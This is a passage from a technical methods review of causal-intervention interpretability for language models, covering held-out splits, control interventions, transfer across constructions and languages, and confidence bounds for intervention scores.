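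One hypothesis was that the network keeps a copy of the first vector. When trained on only 1,000 interventions, the map reached an IIA above 0.99 on them. With the full training set, it reached at most 0.55 in training and stayed near chance (0.5) on the test set. The researchers conclude that the map was too small to represent the complicated function in their proof. The simplest reading of the 0.99 is that the map memorised its training interventions, which testing on new inputs would reveal.

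A more natural hypothesis is that the network computes the two equalities separately, and the result for this one is harder to dismiss. The most complex maps scored above 80% on untrained networks with random weights. The vectors come from a continuous range, so the test inputs were new and a lookup table could not have helped. The most likely explanation is that the map had learned to compare the vectors itself.

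The same thing happened with language models. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is *Juana*. One hypothesis is that a model stores whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then names the other person. If so, researchers can take this stored fact from a source sentence in which the first person gives, insert it into the sentence about Juana and Kristi, and expect the model to answer *Kristi*, even if the source sentence uses different names.

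The researchers tested this on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their non-linear maps swapped half of the re-expressed coordinates in a middle layer and trained for two passes over a million interventions. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task, but the maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. Pythia-410m starts to solve the task at around training step 3,000, but the largest map scored almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training, including before the first step.

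No sentence appeared in both the training and the test data, so this was a held-out test by the usual standard. But a network with random weights has no mechanism for working out who receives the mango, so if it also passes the test, passing is not evidence that a network has the mechanism.

### New sentences with new names

The training and test sets contained different sentences but the same names. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the experiment on pythia-410m with different names in each set. On the untrained model, even the non-linear map no longer found an alignment. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one reasonably well. In the main text, they say only that the map "fails to generalise", which makes the result sound worse for the method than it is, because the map failed only on the untrained model, where there was no alignment to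 find.

The score on the random network appears to have depended on the test reusing names from training. A possible explanation is that a random network represents each name by an arbitrary vector and outputs that name in response to equally arbitrary activations. A map could learn both from a million examples, but not for a name missing from them. A trained network can already copy any name from the sentence, so the map may only have to change which of the two names it copies.

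This comparison covers one model size and one layer. The 31-million and 70-million-parameter models would make a harder test because they are fully trained but still cannot do the task. If a map passed with new names in those models, then even holding out disjoint names would be too weak a test.

The theorem guarantees only a form of overfitting, and overfitted maps should fail on new data. The researchers found that their maps still generalise to ordinary unseen test data, but they do not know why and leave the question to future work.

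A better split does not solve every problem. In one experiment, a simpler map helped where more test inputs of the same kind would not have. If P, Q and R are three equalities between vectors, "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" always has the same truth value as "Q and (P or R)", so a network could compute either one. The researchers trained a network to follow the first formula and store its two halves in the second layer. At that layer, a linear map had an IIA of about 1 for the correct formula and only about 0.75 for the other, while a non-linear map scored almost perfectly for both. When they trained a network on the second formula instead, the linear map again distinguished the two, with an IIA of about 0.65 for the wrong one, but the non-linear map did not.

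Linear maps are less prone than non-linear ones to learning the task themselves. In the name task, they came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and as the model trained, their scores roughly followed its accuracy. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did, which suggests that a linear map can also learn part of a task by itself. To check whether a split is strict enough for a given map, one can train the same map on a randomly initialised copy of the model and test it on the same held-out items. The split is too weak if the map also succeeds on that copy.

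### An intervention that did not transfer

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried to find where a model keeps the carried 1 when it adds two numbers, and got a clear negative result. The model was Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers have published versions from successive stages of training. Dalton used one version from after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and the final version, which was also trained with reinforcement learning.

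In an invented pair that illustrates the design, the base is 2314 + 1523 = 3837, where nothing carries from the units into the tens. The source is 4148 + 3239 = 7387, where the units add up to 17, so a 1 carries. Both sums end in 7, so the last digit does not reveal whether there was a carry. If the swap transfers only the carry, the model should answer the base problem with 3847. Dalton chose pairs in which the carry would change exactly one digit, and counted a success only if the whole answer matched the prediction.

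Dalton used Boundless DAS, the variant of DAS that learns how many coordinates to swap, with 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for tuning and 64 for the final test. Dalton first compared four layers and two positions in the text, then tried three random seeds for the best combination. The intervention was frozen before the final test.

| | After fine-tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates swapped, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
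| Success on tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Success on held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed as predicted | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

On 64 pairs, 1.6% is one success and 12.5% is eight. Eight out of 64 is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 23%, so the final version did not do meaningfully better on the held-out pairs than on the tuning pairs. In the fine-tuned version, the swap altered other digits in more than a third of the cases but almost never moved the carry.

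The interventions had already failed on the tuning items, so the tuning scores do not support the claim that the direction worked in training and then failed to generalise. Dalton gives no success rate for the training pairs, so readers cannot tell whether DAS overfitted them or never fitted them. Papers that report a failed transfer should give the training, tuning and held-out scores.

### What a failure can mean

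The hypothesis may be wrong, because a language model may not add column by column with carries, as people do. Dalton could read the carry off the activations with a linear classifier, which was right 71% to 74% of the time at the end of the prompt, against 57% for always guessing the more common answer. But shifting the activations along the classifier's direction had no more effect on the answer than shifting them along random directions. So the activations contain some information about the carry, at least at that point, but there is no sign that the model uses it in this form. Other models may differ. For two-digit sums, Mueller and colleagues report a best IIA of 65% for DAS on the carry in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B.

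The site may be wrong, since Dalton trained interventions at only four of Olmo-3's 32 layers. The carry may also exist in several places at once. A model that reasons in writing often states the carry before using it, and later steps can read it from there. In another of Dalton's experiments, preventing the model from attending to the step that applies a carry did little more harm than blocking a random step. Blocking the preceding step as well did considerably more harm in the final version. If the model can recover the carry from its own text, a swap at a single position may have little effect even when the hypothesis is right.

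There may be too little data to fit the intervention. A rotation of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million free parameters, and Dalton had 1,024 pairs to fit it. A single direction in pythia-14m has only 128 parameters. Too little data typically shows up as a high training score and a low held-out score, which is another reason to report both.

When a test finds no alignment, the optimisation may have failed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the loss of one map on the name task stayed flat between roughly 4,000 and 6,000 training steps, then suddenly dropped. Anyone who had stopped at step 5,000 would have reported no alignment. The researchers also found no alignment in one of five versions of pythia-410m trained from different seeds, even though that model had learned the task. They attribute this to how the map was trained.

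Alternatively, the code may be non-linear, in which case no rotation can isolate it. In the equality task, linear maps' scores dropped sharply at the third layer, while non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly at all three layers. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a researcher whose linear map fails can switch to a non-linear one, but a non-linear map may succeed even where there is no mechanism. Success with the more flexible map is therefore evidence of a mechanism only if it holds on a stricter split and the same map fails on an untrained copy of the model.

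Dalton mentions distributed and non-linear codes as possible explanations for the null result, but says it could also come from a poor choice of site, poor optimisation or a wrong hypothesis about carrying. A positive control would narrow down the possibilities. One such control is the network that Sutter and colleagues trained to follow a known formula. The linear map recovered that formula, so if the same procedure failed on a similar network, it would be hard to attribute the failure to the procedure.

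A failure at one level is easier to interpret when the intervention has succeeded at another. An intervention that works on new sentences but not on new names probably depends on the names it was trained on. Passing is not conclusive, since a later section describes a carry-the-one feature that is spurious even though it transfers to new problems.

### Choosing the layer and seed without the test items

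Splitting pairs at random can leak test items into the training data. Suppose a researcher has eight acceptable and eight unacceptable phrases, forms all 64 combinations of a base and a source, and holds out 13 combinations at random. Every phrase will almost certainly still occur in the training data, only with other partners. The researcher can avoid this by dividing the phrases before pairing them, then forming pairs only within each part.

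A more common leak comes from choosing the layer, position or seed by its score on the test items. Suppose eight candidate sites each have a true success rate of 5% and are tested on 64 pairs. If the eight results are independent, the best will score about 9% on average, by luck alone. Reporting that figure nearly doubles the apparent effect, even though nothing was trained on the test items. Studies that search every layer and word position compare hundreds of sites, so the inflation can be larger.

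A tuning set lets the researcher choose among the candidates and fix the choice before running the test once. Dalton also tried a simpler intervention, which replaced whole activations, at 31 layer boundaries and with three lengths of text, and ranked the resulting 93 configurations on only 16 problems. The top-ranked configuration's score on those problems would have been a poor guide, because on 64 fresh problems it had an average effect of about zero and never produced the predicted answer.

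Whether the best result is the right one to report depends on the claim. For the small networks, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports the highest IIA out of ten runs next to the average. The theorem is only about whether a good map exists, so the highest IIA is the right number to support it, but it would be the wrong number for estimating how well a typical search recovers a mechanism. Mueller and colleagues likewise report the score for the best layer next to the average over layers. For the carry in Llama-3.1 these are 65% and 54%, so readers can see how much the choice of layer matters. Their benchmark provides a validation set for tuning and a public test set for quick comparisons. The official scores are computed on a private set, which researchers never see and so cannot tune against directly.

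The tuning items should differ from the training items as much as the test items do. If the test uses new names but the tuning set repeats the training names, tuning will favour whichever map has learned those names best. On the ordinary split of the name task, scores on such a tuning set could not even have distinguished a trained model from an untrained one.

With only sixteen phrases, a three-way split leaves very few in each part. A researcher can then avoid having to choose a site by fixing it in advance or by reporting every site. Dalton took the second approach with the 7,744 linear classifiers, fixing their settings before the evaluation and showing the accuracy at every layer in the main results.

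## Measuring whether the effect carries over

A researcher tests a fixed, learned direction on a hundred sentences not used in training and gets an average ODDS of 3.40. Whether that is a strong result depends on the direction's score on its training items and a control intervention's score on the new sentences.

### High raw transfer, low controlled transfer

In this invented example, DAS has learned a direction for grammatical number from sentences like "The key next to the counter", and the researcher tests it on sentences like "The key that the guard found". The base always has a singular subject and the source a plural one. Without intervention, the model gives *is* 12 times the probability of *are* in both sets. The control is a direction that DAS learned from the same training pairs with their labels shuffled.

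| Items | Intervention | P(*is*) | P(*are*) | ODDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Real | 0.10 | 0.45 | log 54 = 3.99 |
| Training | Control | 0.40 | 0.05 | log 1.5 = 0.41 |
| New | Real | 0.10 | 0.25 | log 30 = 3.40 |
| New | Control | 0.15 | 0.15 | log 12 = 2.48 |

The raw score is 3.99 on the training items and 3.40 on the new ones, which suggests that 85% of the effect carries over. After subtracting the control's score, the effect is 3.58 on the training items and 0.92 on the new ones, so only 26% carries over.

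On the new sentences, the control made the model give the two verbs about equal probability. It disrupted whatever marked the subject as singular but did not make the subject plural. That disruption still raises the ODDS score, because a fall from 12:1 to even odds is a move towards the source's verb. IIA has the same weakness, since a model near even odds will give the predicted verb in about half the pairs by chance.

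Both interventions start from the same untouched model, so its probabilities cancel in the subtraction:

ODDS(real) − ODDS(control) = log [ P′(yₛ) / P′(y_b) ] − log [ P″(yₛ) / P″(y_b) ]

Here P′ is the model under the real intervention and P″ is the model under the control. For the new sentences, the controlled figure is log 2.5 − log 1, or 0.92. The model's initial confidence cancels out of this figure, but only if the researcher scores both interventions on the same two words. This rules out controls with arbitrary words such as "dog" and "give".

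Dividing by the training score can make equal effects on new items look different. If two directions both score 3 on new items, but one scored 5 on the training items and the other scored 12, their relative transfer is 60% and 25%. The ratio is meaningless when the training effect is close to zero. A paper that reports relative transfer should therefore also report the undivided scores.

### From one English construction to another

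Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, measured transfer between seven kinds of sentence with a filler and a gap:

- embedded questions after *know* ("I know who the man liked")
- embedded questions after *wonder*
- direct questions ("Who did the man like?")
- relative clauses ("The boy who the man liked")
- clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked")
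- pseudo-clefts, which begin "Who the man liked was"
- topicalisation ("Actually, the boy the man liked")

According to most linguistic theories, these constructions share much of their structure, though each has some features of its own. If a language model uses one mechanism to process them, a direction learned from one construction should also work in another.

The researchers used DAS to train a direction at every layer and word position of Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. In single-source training, they trained the direction on one construction and tested it on the others. This shows which constructions help with which others, and whether the help is mutual. In leave-one-out training, they trained the direction on all constructions but one and tested it on the one left out. This favours a direction that many constructions share.

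For each word position, they averaged ODDS over 400 test sentences (96 for the larger models) at every layer and called the highest of these averages MAX ODDS. They then divided it by the same figure for the constructions in the training set, so a value of 1 means the effect is as large as in training. Each layer has its own direction, and the best layer for a new construction may differ from the best layer for the training constructions. A high normalised value therefore shows that some layer's direction transfers well, but not necessarily the direction that was most effective in training.

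In one-clause sentences, the effect on held-out constructions was significantly larger than on two control tasks at every position. The size of the transfer depended heavily on the position. The coefficients of their regression for the leave-one-out directions in the 1.4-billion model imply these average MAX ODDS:

| Position in "who the man liked" | Construction in training | Held-out construction | Share kept |
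|---|---|---|---|
| *who* | 4.04 | 1.98 | 49% |
| *the* | 3.97 | 2.45 | 62% |
| *man* | 2.99 | 1.95 | 65% |
| *liked* | 11.55 | 10.83 | 94% |

These figures are for test sentences that match the training sentences in animacy, meaning that the filler is a person in both or a thing in both. A mismatch lowered the average at the verb from 11.55 to 7.09 even within a construction seen in training, a much bigger drop than a new construction caused. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in psychology, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily if the words also repeat. But switching from people to things changes the filler from *who* to *what* and, in most of the templates, the expected object from *him* to *it*. One of the two words in the ODDS formula then differs from the one used in training, which alone could account for part of the drop.

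One of the two control tasks is subject–verb agreement. In the other, the model again chooses between a full stop and *him*, but the right choice depends on whether the verb takes an object (*liked*) or not (*ran*). This second task is meant to catch a direction that simply pushes the model towards a full stop, but it can miss one. If sentences with *ran* and *liked* have the same position on the direction, swapping their positions changes nothing, even if moving along the direction would strongly affect the full stop. Before the verb, the two sentences don't differ in anything relevant, so any swap there should have an effect near zero. The low scores show that the direction doesn't carry information about verb type, but they don't rule out a general effect on the full stop.

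Training on other constructions helped embedded questions and relative clauses much less than it helped the rest. To find out why, the researchers turned the single-source results into a network, with an arrow from one construction to another wherever transfer exceeded a threshold. They counted the arrows leaving and entering each construction over a range of thresholds. A construction with many outgoing arrows is a source of transfer, and one with many incoming arrows is a sink.

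Rare constructions tended to be sinks, and common ones tended, more weakly, to be sources. The researchers suggest that models encounter common constructions often enough to develop robust mechanisms for them, then reuse those mechanisms for similar rare constructions. Relative clauses and embedded questions are the most common, with 504 and 308 instances in 16,622 sentences of English web text. But relative clauses were only a weak source, and although pseudo-clefts and topicalisation each occur six times in that corpus, only pseudo-clefts were a strong sink. The researchers attribute both exceptions to grammatical dissimilarity. This is plausible and fits their regression, in which matching grammatical features increased transfer. With so few constructions, though, frequency and similarity together can explain almost any pattern.

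They also applied directions from one-clause sentences to two-clause ones, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked up to *nurse*, lost most of their effect at *said*, and recovered gradually up to *liked*. The early success hardly counts as transfer, because the model reads from left to right and nothing up to *nurse* shows that a second clause is coming.

### From one language to another

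In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) extended the method to fifteen languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They studied number agreement in twelve languages, the gender of pronouns in thirteen (as in "Mary lied because she"), and filler–gap sentences in seven. In a typical test, DAS learns a direction from English pairs like "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". The researchers then use that direction to swap between an Italian base and source, such as "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" and "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola".

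Each direction was tested on 100 unseen pairs per language. For all three phenomena and all four models, the directions transferred significantly more strongly to other languages than to either of two controls. One control paired the same sentences with arbitrary words, and the other applied the direction to a different phenomenon, such as using a number direction on pronoun gender.

To test whether the direction does more than link words that translate each other, such as *is* and *è*, the researchers also measured its effect on verbs that were not training targets, such as *has* and *have*. For number agreement, transfer between languages remained well above the controls. For filler–gap sentences, where they replaced *the* and the full stop with *a* and a comma, transfer was significantly above the arbitrary-word control in only 4 of 12 comparisons. They attribute this partly to the small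 number of languages and partly to normalisation, which divides transfer scores by the scores within each language. The transfer scores were similar to those for the other phenomena before this division, but the scores within each language were much higher, so the resulting ratios were smaller.

To see what governs the strength of transfer, the researchers compared it with typological distance, which is how much the grammars of two languages differ according to a database of syntactic features. They measured transfer here with undivided MAX ODDS, which fell by between 0.32 and 1.04 for each standard deviation increase in distance, depending on the phenomenon and position. The relationship was significant at all nine positions. A drop of 1.04 makes the intervention's shift in the odds about 2.8 times smaller. Language family predicted transfer less well. Transfer within a family was stronger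 than transfer in general for some agreement positions, but never for filler–gap sentences.

The effect of distance, which Boguraev and colleagues take as further evidence against the translation account, is weak evidence. They found that languages with similar grammars also tend to share tokens and related words, so a direction that linked translations might also transfer best between similar languages. The test with *has* and *have* is stronger evidence against that account.

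The pattern of sources and sinks found in English did not reappear. In mGPT, the one model with public training data, the amount of text in a language was only weakly related to outgoing transfer for two of the three phenomena, and it did not have the expected negative relationship with incoming transfer for agreement. Languages that were good sources also tended to be good sinks. These "hubs" were the languages most similar to the others in the sample, with correlations of 0.59 for number, 0.85 for gender and 0.75 for filler–gap sentences. Each correlation is based on 7 to 13 languages, and the researchers call the results suggestive.

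### From pictures to verbs

Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested DAS directions on words added to the models after the directions were learned. They first trained directions for number agreement on ordinary nouns in two Qwen3-VL models, which accept images as well as text. The training and test sentences shared no subjects, intervening nouns or verbs. They then added two new words to each model, one singular and one plural, each as a single token with no visible ending to mark its number.

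Each model learned the new words from either pictures or text. The pictures showed one or two imaginary creatures and had identical captions, such as "Look at the" followed by the new word, so only the picture indicated the number. The text indicated the number itself, for example with "One" or "Several" before the new word. Training changed only the vectors for the two new words. After learning from pictures, the 2-billion-parameter model preferred the correct verb in 74.4% of the test sentences, where guessing would give 50%. With two other sets of pictures, the figures were 67.4% and 69.5%.

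The old directions mostly worked on the new words too. In a regression that pooled DAS with two simpler methods, learning from pictures instead of text changed the average ODDS by −0.068, with a standard error of 0.149 (p = 0.65). The 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.22, so any average disadvantage of pictures is small compared with the fitted ODDS of 4.27 for DAS in the smaller model when no other noun stood between subject and verb. The pooling may hide differences, however, and Studdiford and Misra note a visible gap for DAS in those same simple sentences.

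They chose the layer by its results on ordinary nouns and kept it for the new ones, so this comparison avoids the problem with MAX ODDS. But the scores are raw, with no control intervention to subtract. The experiment is also limited because the model was frozen. A new word could influence the verb only through mechanisms the model already had, so the model treats it much like other nouns, as expected. The experiment does show that DAS had found a direction that wasn't tied to the nouns in its training set.

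### When the hypothesis holds for some inputs only

An average doesn't show how the effect is distributed across items. If a direction keeps half its effect on average on new items, it may have half the effect on every item, or its full effect on half of them and none on the rest. In the second case, the hypothesis may be right about some inputs and wrong about others, so researchers should look at the scores item by item.

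A few exceptions can lower IIA a lot because every swap involves two inputs. Suppose that, out of ten inputs, swaps work in both directions between any two of seven, but the other three fail with every input. Only 21 of the 45 possible pairs succeed, so the IIA is 47%, even though the hypothesis is perfect for 70% of the inputs. Adding one of the failing inputs to the seven lowers the IIA on that subset from 100% to 75%, and adding a second lowers it to 58%.

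Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, base a method on this trade-off. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Possible hypotheses about any one layer include that it holds the sum of the first two numbers, or that it still holds each number separately. The numbers were separate in the first four layers, and the model had finished the addition by layer 11. In the layers between, every informative hypothesis was only partly right.

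Their method assigns different inputs to different hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the researchers first record which pairs of inputs can be swapped successfully. They rank the inputs by their number of successes and add them to a group one by one, as long as the group's IIA stays above a chosen threshold. The hypothesis with the largest group gets those inputs, and the procedure repeats with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end go to the trivial hypothesis that the layer contains whatever determines the answer. The researchers define the strength of the combined hypothesis as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial one.

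They also trained GPT-2 small to evaluate 64 logical expressions. At layer 10, single hypotheses with an IIA of 100% covered at most half of the inputs. One combination of two hypotheses covered 75%, and another covered 88%. When the researchers lowered the IIA threshold to 80%, every single and combined hypothesis covered all the inputs, so coverage could not distinguish them.

These percentages measure how well the combinations fit known inputs. The grouping is based on the results of the same swaps it summarises, and DAS had trained on 4,096 swaps, which equals the number of ordered pairs of 64 inputs. A list of inputs for which a hypothesis works doesn't predict whether it will work for a new one. That requires a rule, such as "the model adds the first two numbers first when both are small", which a researcher can fix using some inputs and check on others. Without a rule, a researcher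 can use partial transfer as an excuse to discard the failures.

### Choosing a control that could fail the result

The value of a controlled score depends on how closely the control resembles the real intervention. In *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), the choice of control decided the outcome. Models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a false hint, a sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models rarely mentioned the hint when they then explained their answers, which left open whether the process that produces the explanation still draws on it.

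Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that predict from the activations which option the hint had named, removed the component along them, and measured the change in the model's prediction at the start of the explanation. In the strongest case, the directions reconstructed the relevant differences between activations almost perfectly (R² = 0.95). But directions fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of it came from the procedure and the site and did not require information about which option the hint had named. A control using only random directions, drawn to match the way activations at that site vary, would have missed this, because removing the fitted directions had a larger effect than removing random ones.

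Eftekharizadeh sets a limit for this share:

R = |control effect| / |real effect|

The real effect must first be distinguishable from zero. The upper end of the 95% interval for R must then be below 0.50, so that a small but uncertain ratio does not pass. In the invented example about the key, R is 0.10 on the training items but 0.73 on the new ones, and 0.73 would fail.

Random directions are a particularly lenient control if they change the activation by a different amount than the learned intervention does. In DAS, an intervention moves the base by |(s − b)·a|. For a random unit vector in d dimensions, this is typically only 1/√d of the distance between the source and the base, or about 9% in pythia-14m, which has 128 dimensions. A random direction may therefore have little effect simply because it barely changes the activation. Drawing it to match the variation of real activations helps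 but does not guarantee equal changes, so Eftekharizadeh measures and reports their size. One further model met the criterion on one measure, but its real and control interventions changed the activations by different amounts, which weakens the result.

Controls with wrong labels have weaknesses too. In a task with only two labels, shuffling leaves about half of them correct, and the contradictory examples may keep DAS from learning anything. Swapping the two labels throughout, as in the island study, gives DAS a consistent target. But scoring this control on the true labels may give a negative ODDS, and subtracting a negative score makes the real effect look larger than its raw score. Arbitrary words also give DAS a consistent target, but it may be hard to reach because the model hardly ever predicts those words in that context. Reporting the control's own score next to the difference is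 safest.

### How precise is the score?

With a fixed number n of independent tests and a score between 0 and 1, such as IIA, a simple formula gives a margin of error that holds whatever the distribution of the scores:

margin = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. A hundred tests give a margin of 0.14, so an observed IIA of 0.90 is compatible with a true value as low as 0.76. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes 738 tests. ODDS has no upper limit, so the formula does not apply unless one caps the scores.

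This calculation assumes that the researcher chose n in advance. In practice people look at the results after a hundred swaps, and stop if they like them or continue if they don't. Each look is another chance to get a lucky result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts the confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every test and guarantees with 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value. The simplest version divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points by replacing δ with 6δ/(π²n²). This widens the margin after a hundred tests from 0.14 to 0.26.

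A second version needs far fewer tests and works like a series of bets. For each candidate value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is correct, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the probability that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. We can therefore rule out any m for which the stake grows that much. When the scores vary little, wrong values are ruled out quickly. Asiaee tested this on groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had linked to a task with people's names. Restoring the activations of 13 heads recovered 97% of the model's normal behaviour on average. The simple version needed 1,875 tests to establish a recovery of at least 90%, while the betting version needed 102.

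Researchers may also want to concentrate on inputs where the intervention seems to fail. This finds exceptions faster but distorts the average. Suppose an intervention works in 90% of ordinary cases and 20% of hard ones, and hard cases make up 10% of the population. The true success rate is 83%. If the researcher draws hard cases 37% of the time, the plain average is only 64%. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each result by its probability in the target population divided by its probability in the sample. Hard cases get a weight of 0.10/0.37 = 0.27 and ordinary ones 0.90/0.63 = 1.43, which brings the average back to 83%. A fixed share of the sample always comes from the original population, which keeps any weight from becoming huge.

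Searching for the best site calls for another correction. A researcher who compares K layers and positions can divide δ by K. With 100 sites and 100 tests per site, this increases the margin of the fixed-n formula from 0.14 to 0.20.

The margin doesn't hold if n counts sentences but the claim is about items such as verb phrases. The island study held out four verb phrases, so n is closer to 4 than to 100, and the same formula gives a margin of 0.68, which is too wide to rule out much. The population also includes the interventions, so a result for one way of sampling them may not hold for another. When Asiaee tested a compressed version of an image classifier by swapping each of its hidden units with a probability of 0.1, the compressed version agreed with the original in 98% of cases, but agreement was only 56% when the probability was 0.5.

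### A shared direction need not be the usual route

Asiaee points out that such intervals address estimation (how often a swap works), not identification (whether the hypothesis describes what the model does). Transfer results have the same limit. If one direction works in both questions and clefts, the later layers respond to it in both. But in ordinary processing, the model might still determine whether there is a gap by separate means in each construction, without using this direction or any other shared one.

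The filler–gap results show why strong transfer may not indicate a common mechanism. Transfer was almost complete at the verb, right before the prediction, and weakest at the filler, where the constructions first differ from their gapless partners. Most of these sentences lead to a similar choice between an object and a word or punctuation mark that follows a gap. Separate mechanisms could feed into the same final steps, and a direction that acts on those steps would transfer very well. The weaker transfer at early positions is more relevant to the claim of a common mechanism, because most of the computation happens after those positions.

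Even a direction that is part of the model's normal computation may capture only some of that computation. The multilingual study gives the example of Arabic, which has a dual form for two things as well as a singular and a plural. An English number direction might work less well in Arabic, but a researcher could not tell from the lower score that the model's treatment of number in Arabic includes a third category.

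## Correlating the intervention with graded behaviour

A direction learned from clear cases can also be tested on unclear ones. Boguraev and Mahowald trained their blocking direction only on clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable phrases, so if it also ranks the partly acceptable ones, that ranking didn't come from the loss. The direction would then carry either the quantity the model uses to grade the phrases or something that varies with it.

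Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) used this kind of test before DAS existed, in *Semantic projection*. They worked with word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from how often words occur near each other. They drew a line from the vectors for *small*, *little* and *tiny* to those for *large*, *big* and *huge*, then projected the vectors for animal names onto it. The positions predicted how people rated the animals' sizes. For other categories and properties, two extremes often failed to define a scale for the cases in between. Over 52 combinations of a category and a property, the median correlation between positions and ratings was 0.47, with results ranging from 0.94 for the gender of first names to −0.15 for the cost of cities.

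### Effect and position

A learned direction can be correlated with behaviour in two ways. For the effect correlation, the researcher swaps the direction on every graded item, measures the ODDS for each, and checks whether items with stronger behaviour show larger effects. For the position correlation, the researcher lets the model process each item without intervening, projects its activation onto the direction, and checks whether the position along the direction varies with the strength of the behaviour.

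Boguraev and Mahowald used the effect correlation for the direction they had trained on ordinary questions, and the position correlation for the blocking direction. Both are correlations with the same 33 wh-licensing scores, so they are easy to confuse, but they test different claims. A strong position correlation shows that the activation contains information about the behaviour, even if later layers don't use it, as largely seemed to be the case at the early positions in pythia-410m and Qwen2-0.5b. An effect shows that later layers respond to a change along the direction, even if that change never occurs without the intervention. Sutter and colleagues point out that a direction can change a verb's number without distinguishing singular from plural inputs.

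### Why the effect has to follow the score

The wh-licensing score and ODDS have the same algebraic form, which creates a problem for the effect correlation that Boguraev and Mahowald do not discuss. Take the log-odds of a gap, log [P(full stop) / P(*the*)], in three situations:

- u is its value after the *what* sentence
- v is its value after the *that* sentence
- w is its value after the *that* sentence when the intervention inserts material from the *what* sentence

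The wh-licensing score and the ODDS that Arora and colleagues defined then become

wh-licensing = u − v

ODDS = w − v

If the swap replaces everything that the rest of the computation uses, for instance the whole output of the last layer at the last word, then w = u and the two measures are equal for every phrase. Their correlation is then 1 whatever the mechanism, even in a model with a separate rule for each of the 33 phrases. Using bits for one measure and natural logarithms for the other wouldn't change the correlation, because it only multiplies one measure by a constant.

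A one-dimensional swap transfers less than the whole state. But if it transfers the same share c of the response in every phrase, ODDS is c times the licensing score and the correlation is again 1. The correlation can fall below 1 only if the share differs between phrases or the measurements contain noise.

Some correlation would remain even if the intervention were unrelated to the model's normal response, because v appears in both formulas. If u, v and w varied independently across phrases and by equal amounts, the expected correlation would be 0.5. With 33 phrases, a correlation of 0.5 is well above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

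The high correlation in the island study is therefore weak evidence that islands block the ordinary filler–gap mechanism. The result is still somewhat informative, because a direction that failed on the acceptable phrases would have produced a low correlation. It suggests that the direction from ordinary questions transfers a fairly even share of the response across phrases.

### Dividing by what there is to transfer

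That share is the more informative quantity, and a researcher can compute it for each phrase:

share = ODDS / wh-licensing = (w − v) / (u − v)

Suppose two phrases have licensing scores of 8 and 1, and the swap has an ODDS of 6 for the first and 0.75 for the second. The share is 75% in both, so the ordinary direction carries most of the model's response to *what*, even where the response is small. If the second ODDS were 0.1, the share would be only 10%, and something other than that direction would have to carry most of the small response in the second phrase. The raw effects fall from the first phrase to the second in both cases, so the effect correlation would hardly distinguish the two cases.

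Both measures must now use the same logarithm base. If ODDS is in natural logarithms and the licensing score is in bits, a complete transfer gives a share of 0.69 instead of 1.

The share is unstable when the licensing score is close to zero. In gpt2, "went home and got" scores 4.70 and "called his boyfriend and painted" scores 0.25. An error of 0.5 in the ODDS changes the share by 0.11 for the first phrase and by 2 for the second. In Qwen2-0.5b, where the second phrase scores 0.01, the same error changes its share by 50. For "ate candy and developed", gpt2's score is negative, so the share means little.

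One remedy is to set a minimum licensing score in advance and compute shares only above it. Another is to divide the total ODDS of a group of phrases by their total licensing score. A third avoids division by fitting

w = cu + dv + e

across the phrases. If the swap always transfers the share c, then d is 1 − c and e is zero. The fit shows how far the final odds follow the source after allowing for where the base started. None of these methods says much about fully blocked phrases, because the model shows almost no response there to explain.

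The same problem arises in reverse for the blocking mechanism. If a researcher inserts the position of "looked down and saw" into each of the other phrases, those that already favour a gap have the least room to shift further towards one. Effects will therefore tend to be smaller for more acceptable phrases, even if the direction plays no part in how the model grades them.

### How two clear groups produce a high correlation

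The choice of phrases can force the position correlation to be high, although the algebra does not. A direction that encodes only two classes, with all eight acceptable phrases at +1 and all eight unacceptable ones at −1, contains no information about degree. The published gpt2 scores are enough to calculate the position correlation such a direction would have, though Boguraev and Mahowald did not do so.

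Let x be a phrase's position and y its licensing score. The mean of x is zero, so

r = Σx(y − ȳ) / √( Σx² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ) = 37.35 / √(16 × 101.88) = 0.93

The result is also 0.93 for pythia-410m and Qwen2-0.5b. Differences within each group are small compared with the gap between the groups, so ignoring them has little effect.

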